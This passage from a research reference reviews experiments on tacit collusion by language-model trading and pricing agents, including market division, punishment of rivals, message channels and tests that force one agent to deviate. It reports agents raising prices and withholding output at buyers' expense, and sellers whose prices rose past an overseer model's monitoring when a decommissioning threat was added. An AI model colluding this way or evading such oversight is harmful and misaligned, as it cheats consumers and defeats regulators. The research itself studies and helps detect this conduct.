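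Firms must also find the same pattern without discussing it, which is easier if one option stands out to all of them. Game theorists call such an option a focal point. Zero is a natural focal point for output, but 25 units is not, at least for an agent that has not been told the demand curve. An agent alone in a market can find the monopoly quantity by trial and error. Two agents that share a market must together find the quantity that maximizes their joint profit, while each is changing the prices that the other is learning from.

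The harder problem is deciding who gets which market. Unequal costs can settle this, even when they are as close as 49 and 50, although so small a difference has little effect on the incentive to cheat.

### What people do in the same situation

Roux and colleagues tested these ideas with 160 students in Zurich. Each student ran one of two firms that could sell in two markets, and played with the same partner for 20 rounds without communicating. The price in each market was 74 minus the total output there. Each unit cost a firm 2 in its home market and 2, 4 or 10 in its rival's, depending on the group. In most groups, each firm's home market was shown in that firm's colour. One group with equal costs saw no market colours, and Roux and colleagues afterwards defined each firm's home market as the one where it had the larger share.

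| Cost in rival's market | Output at home: equilibrium, observed | Output in rival's market: equilibrium, observed | Both firms stayed at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.7, 30.8 | 18.7, 12.3 | 9.7% |
| 4 | 24.7, 29.2 | 22.7, 14.8 | 13.3% |
| 2 | 24.0, 27.3 | 24.0, 16.0 | 28.9% |
| 2, no market colours | 24.0, 27.5 | 24.0, 19.6 | 12.7% |

People sold less in the rival's market than the equilibrium predicts, even when it cost them nothing extra to sell there. Their output at home was close to the most profitable response to the rival's output, but in the rival's market it was about five units below the most profitable level. The GPT-4.1 agents in Lin and colleagues' representative run also behaved like ordinary profit-maximisers at home and restricted output only in the rival's market.

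Roux and colleagues attribute part of this restraint to tacit collusion. The restraint was greater in rounds with high joint profits, and the gap between home and export sales shrank by about 3.6 units in the last round, with no future cooperation left to protect. But some restraint remained even when joint profits were low, so they do not think collusion explains all of it.

Focal points seem to matter. Among pairs with equal costs, both firms stayed in their home markets more than twice as often when colours marked the markets. However, each coloured group had only 18 pairs, and a test across all four groups found no significant difference in how often this happened. In the group without colours, the average gap between home and export sales is partly an artefact, because defining a firm's home as the market where it sells more makes even random variation look like a preference for home.

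Both firms stayed in their home markets least often in the group where selling in the rival's market costs 10, although theory predicts that complete division should be easier to sustain there. By the method used above, the threshold is 0.45 in that group, compared with 0.69 when costs are equal. Roux and colleagues call the result puzzling and would like to see whether it can be replicated.

People also divided the markets much less completely than the GPT-4.1 agents. In the coloured group with equal costs, average sales of 27.3 and 16.0 correspond to a CV of 0.26, whereas each GPT-4.1 agent in the representative run sold only one product, for a CV of 1. But the agents had a larger relative cost advantage and more rounds, and their prompt stated that making none of a product could be justified, so the comparison does not show that language models are more inclined than people to divide markets.

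### Who gains, and what buyers face

When firms in a shared market restrict output or raise prices together, their rivals can exploit it. In Deshpande and Jacobson's quantity experiments, the smallest firm increased its output while the others restricted theirs. In a price market, a firm can exploit its rivals by charging slightly less.

Lee measured this with four inexpensive models from different companies, each running one or more of the four firms in a market. Google's Gemini always opened at 3.00, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and then lowered its price. When two Gemini firms faced two DeepSeek firms, Gemini's prices averaged 1.85 at the end and DeepSeek's 1.79. Because of that six-cent difference, each DeepSeek firm earned 87% of the possible gain from collusion, while each Gemini firm earned 59%. DeepSeek did much worse without Gemini, averaging only 24% when it ran all four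 firms.

The gap persisted because Gemini rarely responded to it. After round 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini firm, that firm lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time. Lee concludes that the firm that leads a price increase is not the one that profits most, so rules that hold the leader liable could miss the firm that gains the most.

When firms divide markets, a firm cannot take a little of its rival's profit by cutting its price slightly, because it does not sell in the rival's market. It has to enter that market, which is much more visible than a small price cut. How the firms share the gains depends mainly on which markets each receives and how well each manages its own.

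When costs are equal, buyers pay the same price under either form of collusion. In a shared market, though, they can still switch firms if one runs short or begins to cheat on the agreement, while in a divided market they depend on a single seller until another firm enters.

### Price experiments with unequal agents

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer began this line of research with GPT-4 agents, which soon charged more than the competitive price. Lee recounts that the agents' written plans showed concern about starting price wars. Each market paired two copies of the same model. Researchers have since studied what happens when the firms are less alike.

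*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* varied the agents' patience through their prompts. Two DeepSeek agents with a discount factor of 0.95 settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. When one agent had a discount factor of 0, the gap fell to 10%, and when both did, prices were competitive.

In theory, one completely impatient agent should have ended the collusion entirely. In the run shown in the study, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60, although the impatient agent's most profitable response was about 1.55 by this report's calculation. Some of the remaining markup may therefore reflect imprecise pricing rather than cooperation.

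Other differences between the agents also affected prices. Prices were only 7% above the competitive level when one agent could not see its rival's past prices. They were 2% to 8% above it, and never settled, when a language model faced a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely changed the outcome. The larger model held its price fairly steady, and the smaller one learned to follow.

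The same study also varied the number of sellers. It compares every average price with 1.47, the equilibrium price for two firms, but the equilibrium price falls as firms are added, so the comparison understates how well collusion held up in larger markets. The table uses the correct equilibrium price for each number of firms.

*Average prices from the fragility study; benchmarks and last column are this reference's own calculations.*

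| Sellers | Average price | Equilibrium price | Monopoly price | Markup reported | Markup recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% |

Three agents charged exactly the monopoly price. Collusion weakened as more firms joined, but five agents still priced well above the competitive level. Their prices never settled. The lowest price in the final round averaged 1.51, so a typical price was probably higher.

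Lee's results cast some doubt on the idea that using different models protects buyers. Across all combinations, mixed-model markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. A market with two Gemini and two Claude firms captured 92% of the possible gain from collusion, more than markets using either model alone. Only the market in which each of the four firms used a model from a different company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. These results broadly agree with Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' findings for mixed-model pairs in the two-product game.

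The two games differ more sharply in how agents respond to instructions not to collude. In the fragility study, the average price set by patient GPT-5-mini agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04 when they were given such an instruction, barely above the unit cost of 1. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' quantity game, a prohibition in the prompt had no reliable effect. However, the GPT-5-mini agents' average price went from above the monopoly price to below the equilibrium price, so the change was not simply a switch from collusion to ordinary competition.

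### Which contrasts may come from the experiments' design

In the price experiments by Fish and colleagues, Lee and the fragility study, each firm had only one product to sell and could not leave one market for another, so the agents could not have divided markets by product. The studies therefore don't establish that language models fix prices when they choose prices and divide markets when they choose quantities. Lin and colleagues' 2024 price game did allow division by product, and two of ten pairs did divide the markets, but that game also involved investment and began with equal costs.

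Firms in the two-product game sell identical goods, but those in the price experiments sell imperfect substitutes, so a firm that undercuts its rivals wins only some of their customers. With the parameters that Lee and the fragility study use, sustaining the monopoly price requires a discount factor of at least about 0.39 with two firms and 0.56 with four, by this reference's calculation. The two-firm threshold is lower than either of the equal-cost thresholds in the quantity game. Two agents might therefore collude more readily in these price markets simply because there is less to gain from cheating.

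The information agents see can affect how they compete even when the market stays the same. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, agents selling identical goods kept prices high when they chose a new price every round and saw the full history, including their rival's prices. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents saw only summaries and updated their pricing periodically. Lin and colleagues' agents had different information from both groups.

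Different models and prompts could also explain why the instruction not to collude worked in one game and not in the other. In a price market, an agent can obey by charging less, but in the two-product game with unequal costs, obeying may conflict with its instruction to maximise profit.

A firm that tries to lead others towards higher prices gets some help from a purely self-interested rival when firms set prices, but none when they set quantities. In the two-firm price market, if a rival raises its price from 1.47 to 1.92, a firm's most profitable response is to raise its own price to about 1.66. In the equal-cost quantity game, if a rival cuts its output from 33.3 units to 25, the most profitable response is to expand from 33.3 to 37.5. When a firm leaves a market, however, its rival's self-interested response is to take that market over, as a division requires.

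To separate these effects, researchers would need to run the same model in the same two-product market, hold costs and information fixed, and change only whether it sets prices or quantities. The test would be most informative with equal costs, because price-setting agents would then have the same incentive to break either form of collusion. If they still strongly preferred division, that would suggest they choose it because it is easier to settle on or monitor.

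## Whether anyone punishes a firm that breaks the pattern

Two firms may stay out of each other's markets because each expects the other to retaliate, or because each has stopped considering the other product. Prices, profits and market shares would be the same either way. The difference would show only in how one firm responded if the other entered its market.

Tran and Yu argue that punishing firms that break the pattern defines collusion. Outcome measures, such as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' collusion tier, show where a market falls between competition and a cartel, but not whether anyone would enforce the arrangement. The high prices that Deshpande and Jacobson report as sustained tacit collusion do not show this either. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If prices are high because agents misread the market, a better model or prompt may lower them, but a more capable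 agent might enforce a cartel more effectively. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, add that regulators can monitor outcomes but can deter only agents that follow a rule.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* takes the opposing view, that measuring outcomes is "the only currently feasible diagnostic". It argues that high prices harm consumers whatever process produces them, and that language models are too opaque for anyone to establish why they set a price. Authorities cannot verify how human executives reason either, so they target conduct.

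This view is right about harm. When two firms divide the market in the two-product game and sell the monopoly quantities, buyers lose a third of their surplus whether or not either firm would retaliate. The view is less convincing about feasibility, because retaliation is also conduct and can be tested without knowing what an agent thinks. The test requires one firm to deviate, which a researcher can arrange in a simulation but a regulator usually cannot arrange in a real market. The regulator would have to run the firms' agents in a simulated copy of the market, or compare markets where one firm deviated with similar markets where none did.

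### Copying a market and forcing one agent to cheat

Tran and Yu test for enforcement in four steps:

1. Two agents play normally, and the program saves the state of the market, including its history and the agents' notes.
2. The program copies the market. In the copy, it replaces one agent's decision for a single period, for example with a price 10% lower.
3. Both versions continue for several more periods, with the agents again making their own decisions.
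4. The researchers compare the rival's behaviour in the two versions, and check whether the deviating agent earned more than it did in the version where it never deviated.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of a market could differ even if no firm deviated. To prevent this, Tran and Yu give both copies the same random seeds, the numbers that determine those choices. When they copied a market without forcing a deviation, the models they ran on their own hardware gave identical answers in 94% to 98% of calls. Models reached through OpenAI's service, which follows seeds only approximately, gave identical answers in 23% to 45% of calls. This makes the results for OpenAI's models noisier but does not bias them.

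Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the program makes one of them charge 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full, a response of 1 per unit of the cut. In this pricing game, a firm that cares only about current profit also responds to a rival's cut, by about 0.3 to 0.4 per unit, so a response above zero is not enough to show punishment. Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger response than that, and for a deviation that does not raise the deviating firm's profit.

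The test for punishment includes three kinds of check. Placebos are agents that have no reason to collude, such as an agent told that only the current period counts. Changes of scale alter the market's units but not its incentives, so an agent whose behaviour shifts relative to the benchmarks is following a fixed rule. Known punishers show whether the test can detect punishment. It detected punishment by Q-learning programs, which responded to a price cut by 1.30 per unit, and by agents running on the small open model Qwen3-8B with instructions to punish cuts, which responded by 1.72. In both cases the cut lost money.

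The test can miss punishment when agents cannot clearly see what their rivals do. In the trading market described below, agents told to punish responded strongly when they could see each other's orders. When they could see only the total, their response was indistinguishable from zero, and they punished by mistake when random orders looked like cheating. The two-product game avoids this problem because agents can work out each other's output.

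The procedure is affordable because the tests need about as many model calls as the original run, and the study's OpenAI calls cost about $245 in total.

### A trading market in which restraint means trading less

One of Tran and Yu's two markets is a standard model of trading on private information. In each period, informed traders learn what an asset is worth and place orders. Other traders place random orders, and a market maker sets the price in proportion to the total of all orders. The more the informed traders order, the closer the price moves to the asset's true value and the less they earn on each unit. They can therefore raise their joint profit by trading less.

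A trader's intensity, β, is the size of its order relative to the asset's value. With two informed traders, the expected profit of trader 1 is proportional to

β₁ × (1 − λ × (β₁ + β₂)),

where λ is the effect of one unit of orders on the price. This is the profit formula of a Cournot firm with a straight-line demand curve, with intensity in place of output. The results therefore bear directly on output restriction. As in the equal-cost two-product game, full restraint raises profit by an eighth, and the threat of a permanent return to competition sustains it if the discount factor is at least 9/17.

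The collusion index compares the traders' combined intensity, B, with two benchmarks:

Δ = (B − B_Nash) ÷ (B_cartel − B_Nash).

The index is 0 at the Nash equilibrium and 1 at the joint-profit benchmark. In a market of medium depth, where depth is the relative volume of random trading, the two informed traders' intensities add up to 1.41 at the Nash equilibrium and 1.06 at the joint-profit benchmark. If each trades at 0.91, the total is 1.82 and the index is about −1.2, so they trade more aggressively than they would under competition.

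When the volume of random trading doubles, the equilibrium orders double too, and so do a cartel's, so the index of either stays the same. The index of a fixed rule does not. If both traders always order *b* times the asset's value, then at depth *s*

Δ = 4 × (1 − 1.41 × *b* ÷ *s*).

With *b* at 0.88, the index is −6.0 at a depth of 0.5, −1.0 at a depth of 1 and 1.5 at a depth of 2. Qwen3-8B agents scored close to this, at −5.1, −1.2 and 1.4. They barely took the depth of the market into account, so their scores would have looked like collusion in a study of only the deepest market and like fierce competition in a study of only the thinnest.

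| Agents | Index at depth 0.5 | Index at depth 2 | Rival's response to a deviation at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −5.10 | 1.37 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, with reasoning | 1.21 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Adding a third trader showed that GPT-5.4-nano was not acting as a cartel, although it had looked like one at both depths. At a depth of 2, it traded 1.88 when alone, 0.92 with one rival and 0.91 with two, whereas each member of a three-trader cartel would have cut back to 0.77. The agent seems to have halved its order whenever it had competition, regardless of how many rivals it had, and its rival did not respond to deviations.

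GPT-5.5 traded near the competitive level. Its trading intensity was 1.41 with one rival and 1.14 with two, compared with equilibrium values of 1.41 and 1.15. Tran and Yu ran only ten sessions of 60 periods per condition, but the results varied little.

Across 140 tests of traders without instructions to punish, two showed a significant response, and chance would produce about three. None of the 24 tests in which traders could see each other's orders showed a significant response, although a typical one could have detected a response as small as 0.06. Agents told to punish responded by 0.34. But most prompted traders earned no more than they would at the Nash equilibrium, so they had no cartel profits to protect. Their failure to punish is therefore weak evidence about what agents in a profitable arrangement would do.

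Restraint can also result from a learning error, as it did for Q-learning programs in this market. They went 86% of the way from competition to the cartel, yet rivals never responded when one program deviated. The deviation raised that program's profit by 23% of a period's competitive profit. Programs that gave no weight to future profit traded even less. Random orders sometimes made an aggressive order seem unprofitable, and the programs then stopped trying it.

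### Prompted models that set prices

In the pricing game, Tran and Yu use a price index that is 0 at the equilibrium price of 1.47 and 1 at the monopoly price of 1.93. Qwen3-8B agents scored 1.86 on this index, well above the monopoly level. When Tran and Yu multiplied every price and cost by ten, which does not change the best strategy, the score fell to 0.98. The agents were apparently anchoring on the numbers themselves. When one agent cut its price, its rivals cut theirs by less than a firm maximising current profit would.

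Of nine prompted models, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. When the rival cut its price by 10%, GPT-5.2 lowered its own by 1.01 for each unit of the cut, whereas a firm maximising current profit would have lowered it by 0.37. When told that only the current period counted, GPT-5.2 lowered its price by 0.45 and soon returned to its old price. Despite its willingness to punish, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

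These results also weaken some earlier evidence of punishment. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 agents charged more after their rival charged more, which is consistent with reward and punishment. Tran and Yu repeated the analysis with the open model gpt-oss-20b, but told it that future profits did not count. They found a relationship about twice as strong. An agent with no reason to punish can produce the same correlation, because the best price for the current period depends on the rival's price.

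### What agents learned from a rival that cheated

Tran and Yu also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning, with profit as the reward. They varied the rival it faced in training and paired the trained agent with a copy of itself afterward. The table shows one training run for each kind of rival. The last column is the gain from a 10% price cut over nine periods, as a multiple of one period's competitive profit.

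| Rival in training | Price index | Profit relative to competition | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| A program that copies the agent's last price | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| A program that often undercuts | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The agents trained against the copying program and those trained against the cheating program settled on the same price, twice their cost, and earned almost the same profit. But only the agents trained against the cheating program punished a rival for cutting its price. The others had learned that cutting prices was unprofitable, so they kept their prices high, but they never learned to respond to a cut because the copying program never cut first. A rival could have undercut them at a profit.

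The cheating program charged the monopoly price in about half the periods and undercut it by 10% to 25% in the rest. The agent learned to match its rival's last price, which was profitable because the cheater soon raised its price again. When two such agents competed, each matched the other's cuts, so undercutting was no longer profitable. They enforced the high price even though training had rewarded them only for exploiting a cheater.

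Punishment made a price cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs, though only narrowly in two of them. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. In three other runs the agents matched the cut, but the cut was still profitable because the two firms then took turns charging the lower price. In the remaining two, the copies drove prices down to cost or below.

Even when enforcement succeeded, price cuts of up to 5% remained profitable for the cheater, while cuts of 20% lost money. A costly price war would have stopped the cheater from undercutting for ten periods, but the agents tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to its cuts and never learned to use it. The experiment shows that training can produce enforcement by accident in a small model facing a scripted opponent, but not how often commercial models would learn it.

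### How much cheating a punishment must deter

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso would set a stricter standard. They studied 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same pricing game. When one program was forced to cut its price, its rival cut its price too, and then both prices recovered. The forced cut lost money in 92% of pairs, which fits Tran and Yu's conclusion that these programs punish.

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a price increase, rivals responded almost as they did to a price cut, even though the increase was not an attempt to cheat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best long-term plan for each program, given how its partner would react, and found that following it would have raised profit by 17.5% on average. The programs' reactions therefore made a single price cut unprofitable, but not cheating in general. Prices stayed high because neither program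 tried the better plan.

The disagreement is largely about definitions. Tran and Yu count any response that makes the tested deviation unprofitable as enforcement, whatever rule produces it. This is a reasonable test of whether a particular kind of cheating is profitable. The stricter standard is more appropriate for a claim that firms sustain a cartel by threatening retaliation, because a firm that can cheat profitably over several rounds has no reason to respect the arrangement.

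### A forced re-entry test for divided markets

Nobody has applied this kind of test to market division. Lin and colleagues relied on agents staying out of a market voluntarily, but their two-product game would suit the test well.

Suppose the firms have divided the markets completely, with firm 1 making 60 units of A and firm 2 making 60 of B. The researcher copies the market and, for one round of the copy, makes firm 1 add 20 units of B, the most profitable quantity for it to add. As in the earlier example, the price of B falls from 70 to 60 and firm 1 gains 200. Firm 2's profit falls from 1,800 to 1,200.

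In the next round, both agents decide freely again. The table shows some possible responses by firm 2. In the untouched version, firm 2 would still make 60 units of B and none of A.

| Firm 2's response | Output of B | Output of A | Effect on firm 1 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 0 | Keeps its gain of 200 | Habit |
| Makes room in B | 50 | 0 | Keeps its gain, and would earn 300 a round by staying | Best response in B |
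| Floods B | 80 | 0 | Keeps its gain, but would earn nothing by staying | Attempted punishment |
| Enters A | 60 | 20 | Loses 600 in A | Enforcement |

The test would be easier to interpret than a price cut, which could be either punishment or ordinary profit-seeking, so researchers have to judge whether the cut is unusually large. When firms set quantities, firm 2 would produce less B if it were only seeking profit and expected firm 1 to stay, but it would have to produce more B to punish firm 1 in that market. Punishment would also reduce firm 2's profit. If firm 1 stayed, firm 2 would earn 800 by making 80 units of B, compared with 1,250 by making 50.

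But flooding would take back firm 1's first-round gain only if firm 1 stayed in B and the price fell below its cost of 50. Entering A is much more effective because firm 1 sells 60 units there. If firm 1 has already left B, firm 2 can wipe out the gain by making just over 7 units of A for one round, with the next round's profits weighted at 0.95.

Entering A would also earn firm 2 an extra 200. This profit does not rule out punishment, because firm 2 could have earned the same 200 in every earlier round. A firm that maximised current profit would be selling A in both versions of the market, so a firm that entered A only in the version where firm 1 had entered B would be reacting to that entry.

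It might still be reacting for the wrong reason. A drop in profit could prompt an agent to try something new, or firm 1's move could remind it that entry is possible. Several controls would help:

- Tell firm 2's agent that only the current round counts. If it still enters A only after firm 1's move, concern for future rounds is not the reason.
- Lower demand for B so that its price falls to 60 without any entry. If firm 2 then enters A, it is responding to lower profits and not to its rival.
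- Make firm 1 produce 80 units of A instead of 60. This lowers the price of A but costs firm 2 nothing, so a similar response would suggest that any disturbance sets it off.
- Double the demand for both products at every price, along with the output limit in the prompt. The monopoly output of each product then rises from 60 to 120, and an agent that stays near 60 is following a fixed number.
- Replace firm 2 with a program that makes 20 units of A for one round after any entry into B, to confirm that the test detects known punishment.

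The test would need to vary the size of firm 1's entry into B, because the agents trained against the cheating program deterred large cuts but not small ones. It would also need to vary the entry's length, because firm 2 might ignore a single round. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's electricity study kept the deviating generator on its most profitable response while the others continued to adapt. A similar test here would keep firm 1 in B for several rounds. If firm 2 matched the entry with 20 units of A each time, firm 1 would earn 1,400 per round instead of 1,800, so staying in B would not pay either.

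In their prompt, Lin and colleagues strongly encouraged agents to test changes of 15 to 20 units after settling on a strategy, so firm 2 might take a 20-unit entry for routine experimentation. Firm 2 might also be making test changes of its own, which is why the comparison with an identical copy is important. The same instruction makes simple inertia a somewhat less satisfying explanation for agents that stayed out, because trying a small amount of the abandoned product was the kind of test Lin and colleagues recommended. But they also advised smaller changes as confidence grew, so an agent sure of its strategy could reasonably have skipped the test.

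The test would be most informative with costs of 49 and 50, because so small a difference would give the firms almost no reason to specialise. If firm 2 left its output unchanged after repeated entry, the division would look like a habit that any competitor could exploit. If firm 2 reliably retaliated against entry but not against the harmless disturbances, that would be good evidence of tacit collusion.

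### What agents' notes about retaliation can show

An agent that writes about retaliation may expect its rival to retaliate, or it may plan to retaliate itself. The expectation can keep the agent out of its rival's market, but it gives the rival no reason to stay out of the agent's market. Two agents could therefore write about retaliation and stay out of each other's markets even if neither would respond to the other's entry.

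The GPT-4.1 notes that Lin and colleagues reproduce come closer to showing fear of retaliation. An agent that had almost all of market B wrote a note to itself to watch for the competitor returning to B or suddenly expanding in A. Lin and colleagues see this as a clear sign that it was staying in one market to prevent retaliation. But the agent also wrote that it made little of A because margins there were thin and volatile. It considered raising output of B to as much as 70 units, more than a monopolist would make, and did not say what it would do if its rival came back. The note shows that the agent was thinking about its rival's reactions, which a competitive firm would do too.

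An agent's written concerns can nevertheless influence its behaviour. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* describes how Fish and colleagues rewound finished simulations and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. Prices were significantly higher afterwards. This is much better evidence than finding such text in ordinary notes, because the researchers changed the text and observed the effect. It shows that worry about a price war can keep prices up, but not that the rival would have started one.

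In Tran and Yu's pricing game, open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but did not retaliate when tested. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses and did retaliate, following explicit rules in its plans, such as matching a competitor's price cut in the next round without going lower.

A rule that an agent has been following may not predict what it will do next. Tran and Yu restarted one of GPT-5.2's cartel-like sessions with the same history and written plans, but changed the objective so that only current profit counted. The agent had previously matched cuts in full, but now followed them by 0.40 per unit, about what a firm maximising current profit would do, although its written plan was still to match them. The test involved only four deviations, but it suggests that the agent followed the written rule only while future profit counted.

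Searching notes for suspicious words is even less reliable. The word "punish" appeared 48 times in 382,700 notes and reasoning traces from traders who had no instructions to punish. Each time, it referred to the market moving against the trader, not to a rival.

Following the method of Fish and colleagues, researchers could copy a divided market, delete every mention of retaliation from one agent's notes, and see whether that agent then entered its rival's market more often than in the unedited version. If it did, the expectation of retaliation was helping to keep it out. To find out whether the rival would actually retaliate, researchers would have to force the agent to enter its rival's market.

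## What happens when agents can send each other messages

The agents in the two-product game could see each other's results, but they could not propose a deal, promise to stay out of a market or threaten to enter one. Messages would let them do all three. Messages would also change the firms' legal position, because competition law treats an agreement between rivals much more harshly than parallel conduct.

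No published study appears to have compared how language models play a Cournot game with and without messages, or any game where they could divide several products between them. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from a trading market that resembles a Cournot game, an auction, several price-setting games, a simulated vending-machine business and some tasks that are not markets.

### Messages, market data and private notes

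Agents can send messages to the rival, see data on the rival's output or market share, and write notes to themselves. An experimenter can allow or block each of these separately.

| Channel | Use in dividing markets | Use in restricting output in a shared market |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the rival | Settling which firm takes which product | Naming a quantity for each firm |
| Data on the rival's output or share | Noticing entry | Telling overproduction from weak demand |
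| Notes to itself | Remembering which market it left and why | Remembering a target and how the rival responded to earlier cuts |

Market data help an agent tell a rival's entry from weak demand. In the earlier equal-cost example, entry lowers the price from 75 to 62.5. An agent that also saw its market share fall from 100% to 67% would know that a rival had entered. The pricing agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* colluded less when one of them could not see its rival's past prices.

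An agent's notes can record a decision to leave a market or a plan to retaliate, but its rival never sees them, so agents can agree on anything in advance only by sending messages. Economists call such messages cheap talk when they are free to send, bind no one and do not directly affect profits. Such a promise matters only if the other firm has reason to believe it and to respond.

When firms choose quantities, a promise to produce less can backfire, because a rival that believes it and cares only about current profit will produce more. The promise helps only if the rival expects some later reward for cutting back. A dishonest firm would do better to overstate its planned output. Suppose every unit costs 50 and firm 1 announces that it will make 60 units of A. If firm 2 believes this, it will make only 20, and firm 1 can then make 40 and earn 800 in that market, compared with 556 at the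 equilibrium.

An announcement that a firm is leaving a market works better, because its rival gains by taking over that market. The firm still needs its rival to leave the other market in return, but the agents can state the whole deal in one sentence, and neither has to know the demand curve.

Messages should therefore be most useful for dividing markets when costs are equal. With mirrored costs, each firm already has a reason to favor a different market, but a message could still help because Lin and colleagues' agents did not know their rival's costs.

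### Traders that coordinated in the wrong direction

Tran and Yu came closest to running the missing experiment. In their trading market, the two informed traders can raise their joint profit by both trading less, as firms in a Cournot game can by producing less. Each trader could send a message of up to 30 words with its order, and the other trader read it one period later. The prompt stated that messages did not affect prices or profits.

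They ran 40 sessions of 200 periods for each of three set-ups, using the small open models Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. GPT-5.4-mini then classified 300 randomly chosen messages from each set-up. The percentages below leave out messages stating that the asset's value was zero, since a trader should order nothing in that case anyway.

| Traders | Propose acting together | Propose trading more | Propose trading less | Threats or conditions | Collusion index |
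|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, rival's orders shown | 84% | 54% | 10% | 0% | −6.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, only total orders shown | 79% | 55% | 24% | 0% | −4.8 |
| Mistral-7B, rival's orders shown | 16% | 18% | 16% | 6% | −2.4 |

Most of Qwen3-8B's messages proposed acting together, but proposals to trade more far outnumbered proposals to trade less. One message reads: "V is positive. Let's buy in coordination to maximize profit." V is the asset's value, which both traders already know. A cartel would instead buy less than competing traders do.

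The traders' orders were consistent with these messages. On the collusion index, where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, Qwen3-8B agents scored −1.2 at this market depth without messages, and −4.8 and −6.5 with them. The scores with messages are imprecise, with margins of error of 1.3 and 2.5, but both are clearly below the score without messages. By this reference's calculation, the scores with messages correspond to orders of about 1.6 and 1.9 times the asset's value. The figure was 0.91 without messages, and would be 0.71 at the equilibrium and 0.53 in a cartel. Orders as large as those with messages push the price above the asset's value, so both traders lose money.

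The agents made almost no threats. Mistral-7B sent some conditional messages, but most were contrarian, such as an offer to buy if the other trader sold. It never made a response conditional on the rival trading more than agreed. No message in any run contained "punish", "cheat" or "betray".

Tran and Yu also forced traders to deviate, and found no significant response from their rivals. This is weak evidence about whether talking agents would defend a cartel, because the Qwen3-8B traders were ordering so much that the most profitable deviation was typically to order less, which a rival has no reason to punish. The models were also small, and a more capable one might work out that the traders gain by ordering less. Tran and Yu acknowledge that negotiation or longer memories could enable collusion that their tests missed.

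### Sellers that asked for more and sold less

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared markets with and without messages between sellers. Five sellers and five buyers, all running on GPT-4.1, traded lots of metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. After each round, the program matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices and set each trade price halfway between the two. The competitive price was 90.

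In ten sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. In another ten, the sellers could not communicate. With messages, asking prices stayed above 90 and became more alike over time. Without messages, asking prices were no longer above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. The sellers' private reasoning also contained more signs of coordination when they could send messages.

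Higher asking prices did not bring higher profits. The sellers earned less in total with messages, apparently because they sold much less.

| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | 90.52 | 87.71 |
| Sellers' total profit | 450.60 | 612.82 |
| Lots sold, out of a possible 150 | about 43 | about 79 |
| Buyers' total gain | about 410 | about 980 |

*The last two rows are this reference's own estimates, from the sellers' profit and average margin.*

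If these estimates are right, messages cut sales by almost half and buyers' gains by more than half. The sellers restricted output in effect, but they didn't benefit from it. In a Cournot market, selling less raises the price of every remaining unit. Here every buyer would pay up to 100 for every lot, so the sellers' best joint plan was to sell all 150 lots at just under 100, and a seller that held out too long lost the sale.

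The profit difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals for profit overlap (381 to 521 with messages, 385 to 919 without), as do those for trade prices. Sellers that could communicate also turned more of their high asking prices into profit towards the end of the session, so they might have done better in a longer one.

The channel's presence alone may have influenced the sellers. Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to read it as "an implicit nudge towards collusive behavior", although the prompt did not suggest using it to collude. A company that connected its agent to a competitor's would create the same nudge, so the result is still relevant to real markets. But it does not show whether prices rose because of what the sellers told each other.

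When an overseer model scored the sellers' messages for collusion and the prompt warned sellers that they could lose their trading licences, the average trade price fell from 90.52 to 86.24. But when the sellers also received a message from their chief executive threatening to decommission them if margins were too low, the price rose to 96.16 despite the monitoring.

### Agents that agree on prices

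Researchers have let language models discuss prices since 2023. In *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT* (2023), two agents could talk each round, up to three times and about any topic, before choosing their prices. *Shall We Team Up* (2024) describes a similar comparison, in which agents colluded whether or not they could exchange messages. Agents that could talk made explicit price agreements within the first 30 rounds but took about 200 rounds to reach the cartel price. In one setting with messages, prices converged between 7 and 8, about the same as without messages.

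Agents that exchange messages can reach the same price with or without an agreement, so the final price alone does not show whether they agreed. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), sellers announced a price and added a short comment each turn. In one simulation, they raised their prices in steps and matched each other until they all charged 15. In another, they proposed and agreed on 15 in the first turn and spoke of avoiding price wars.

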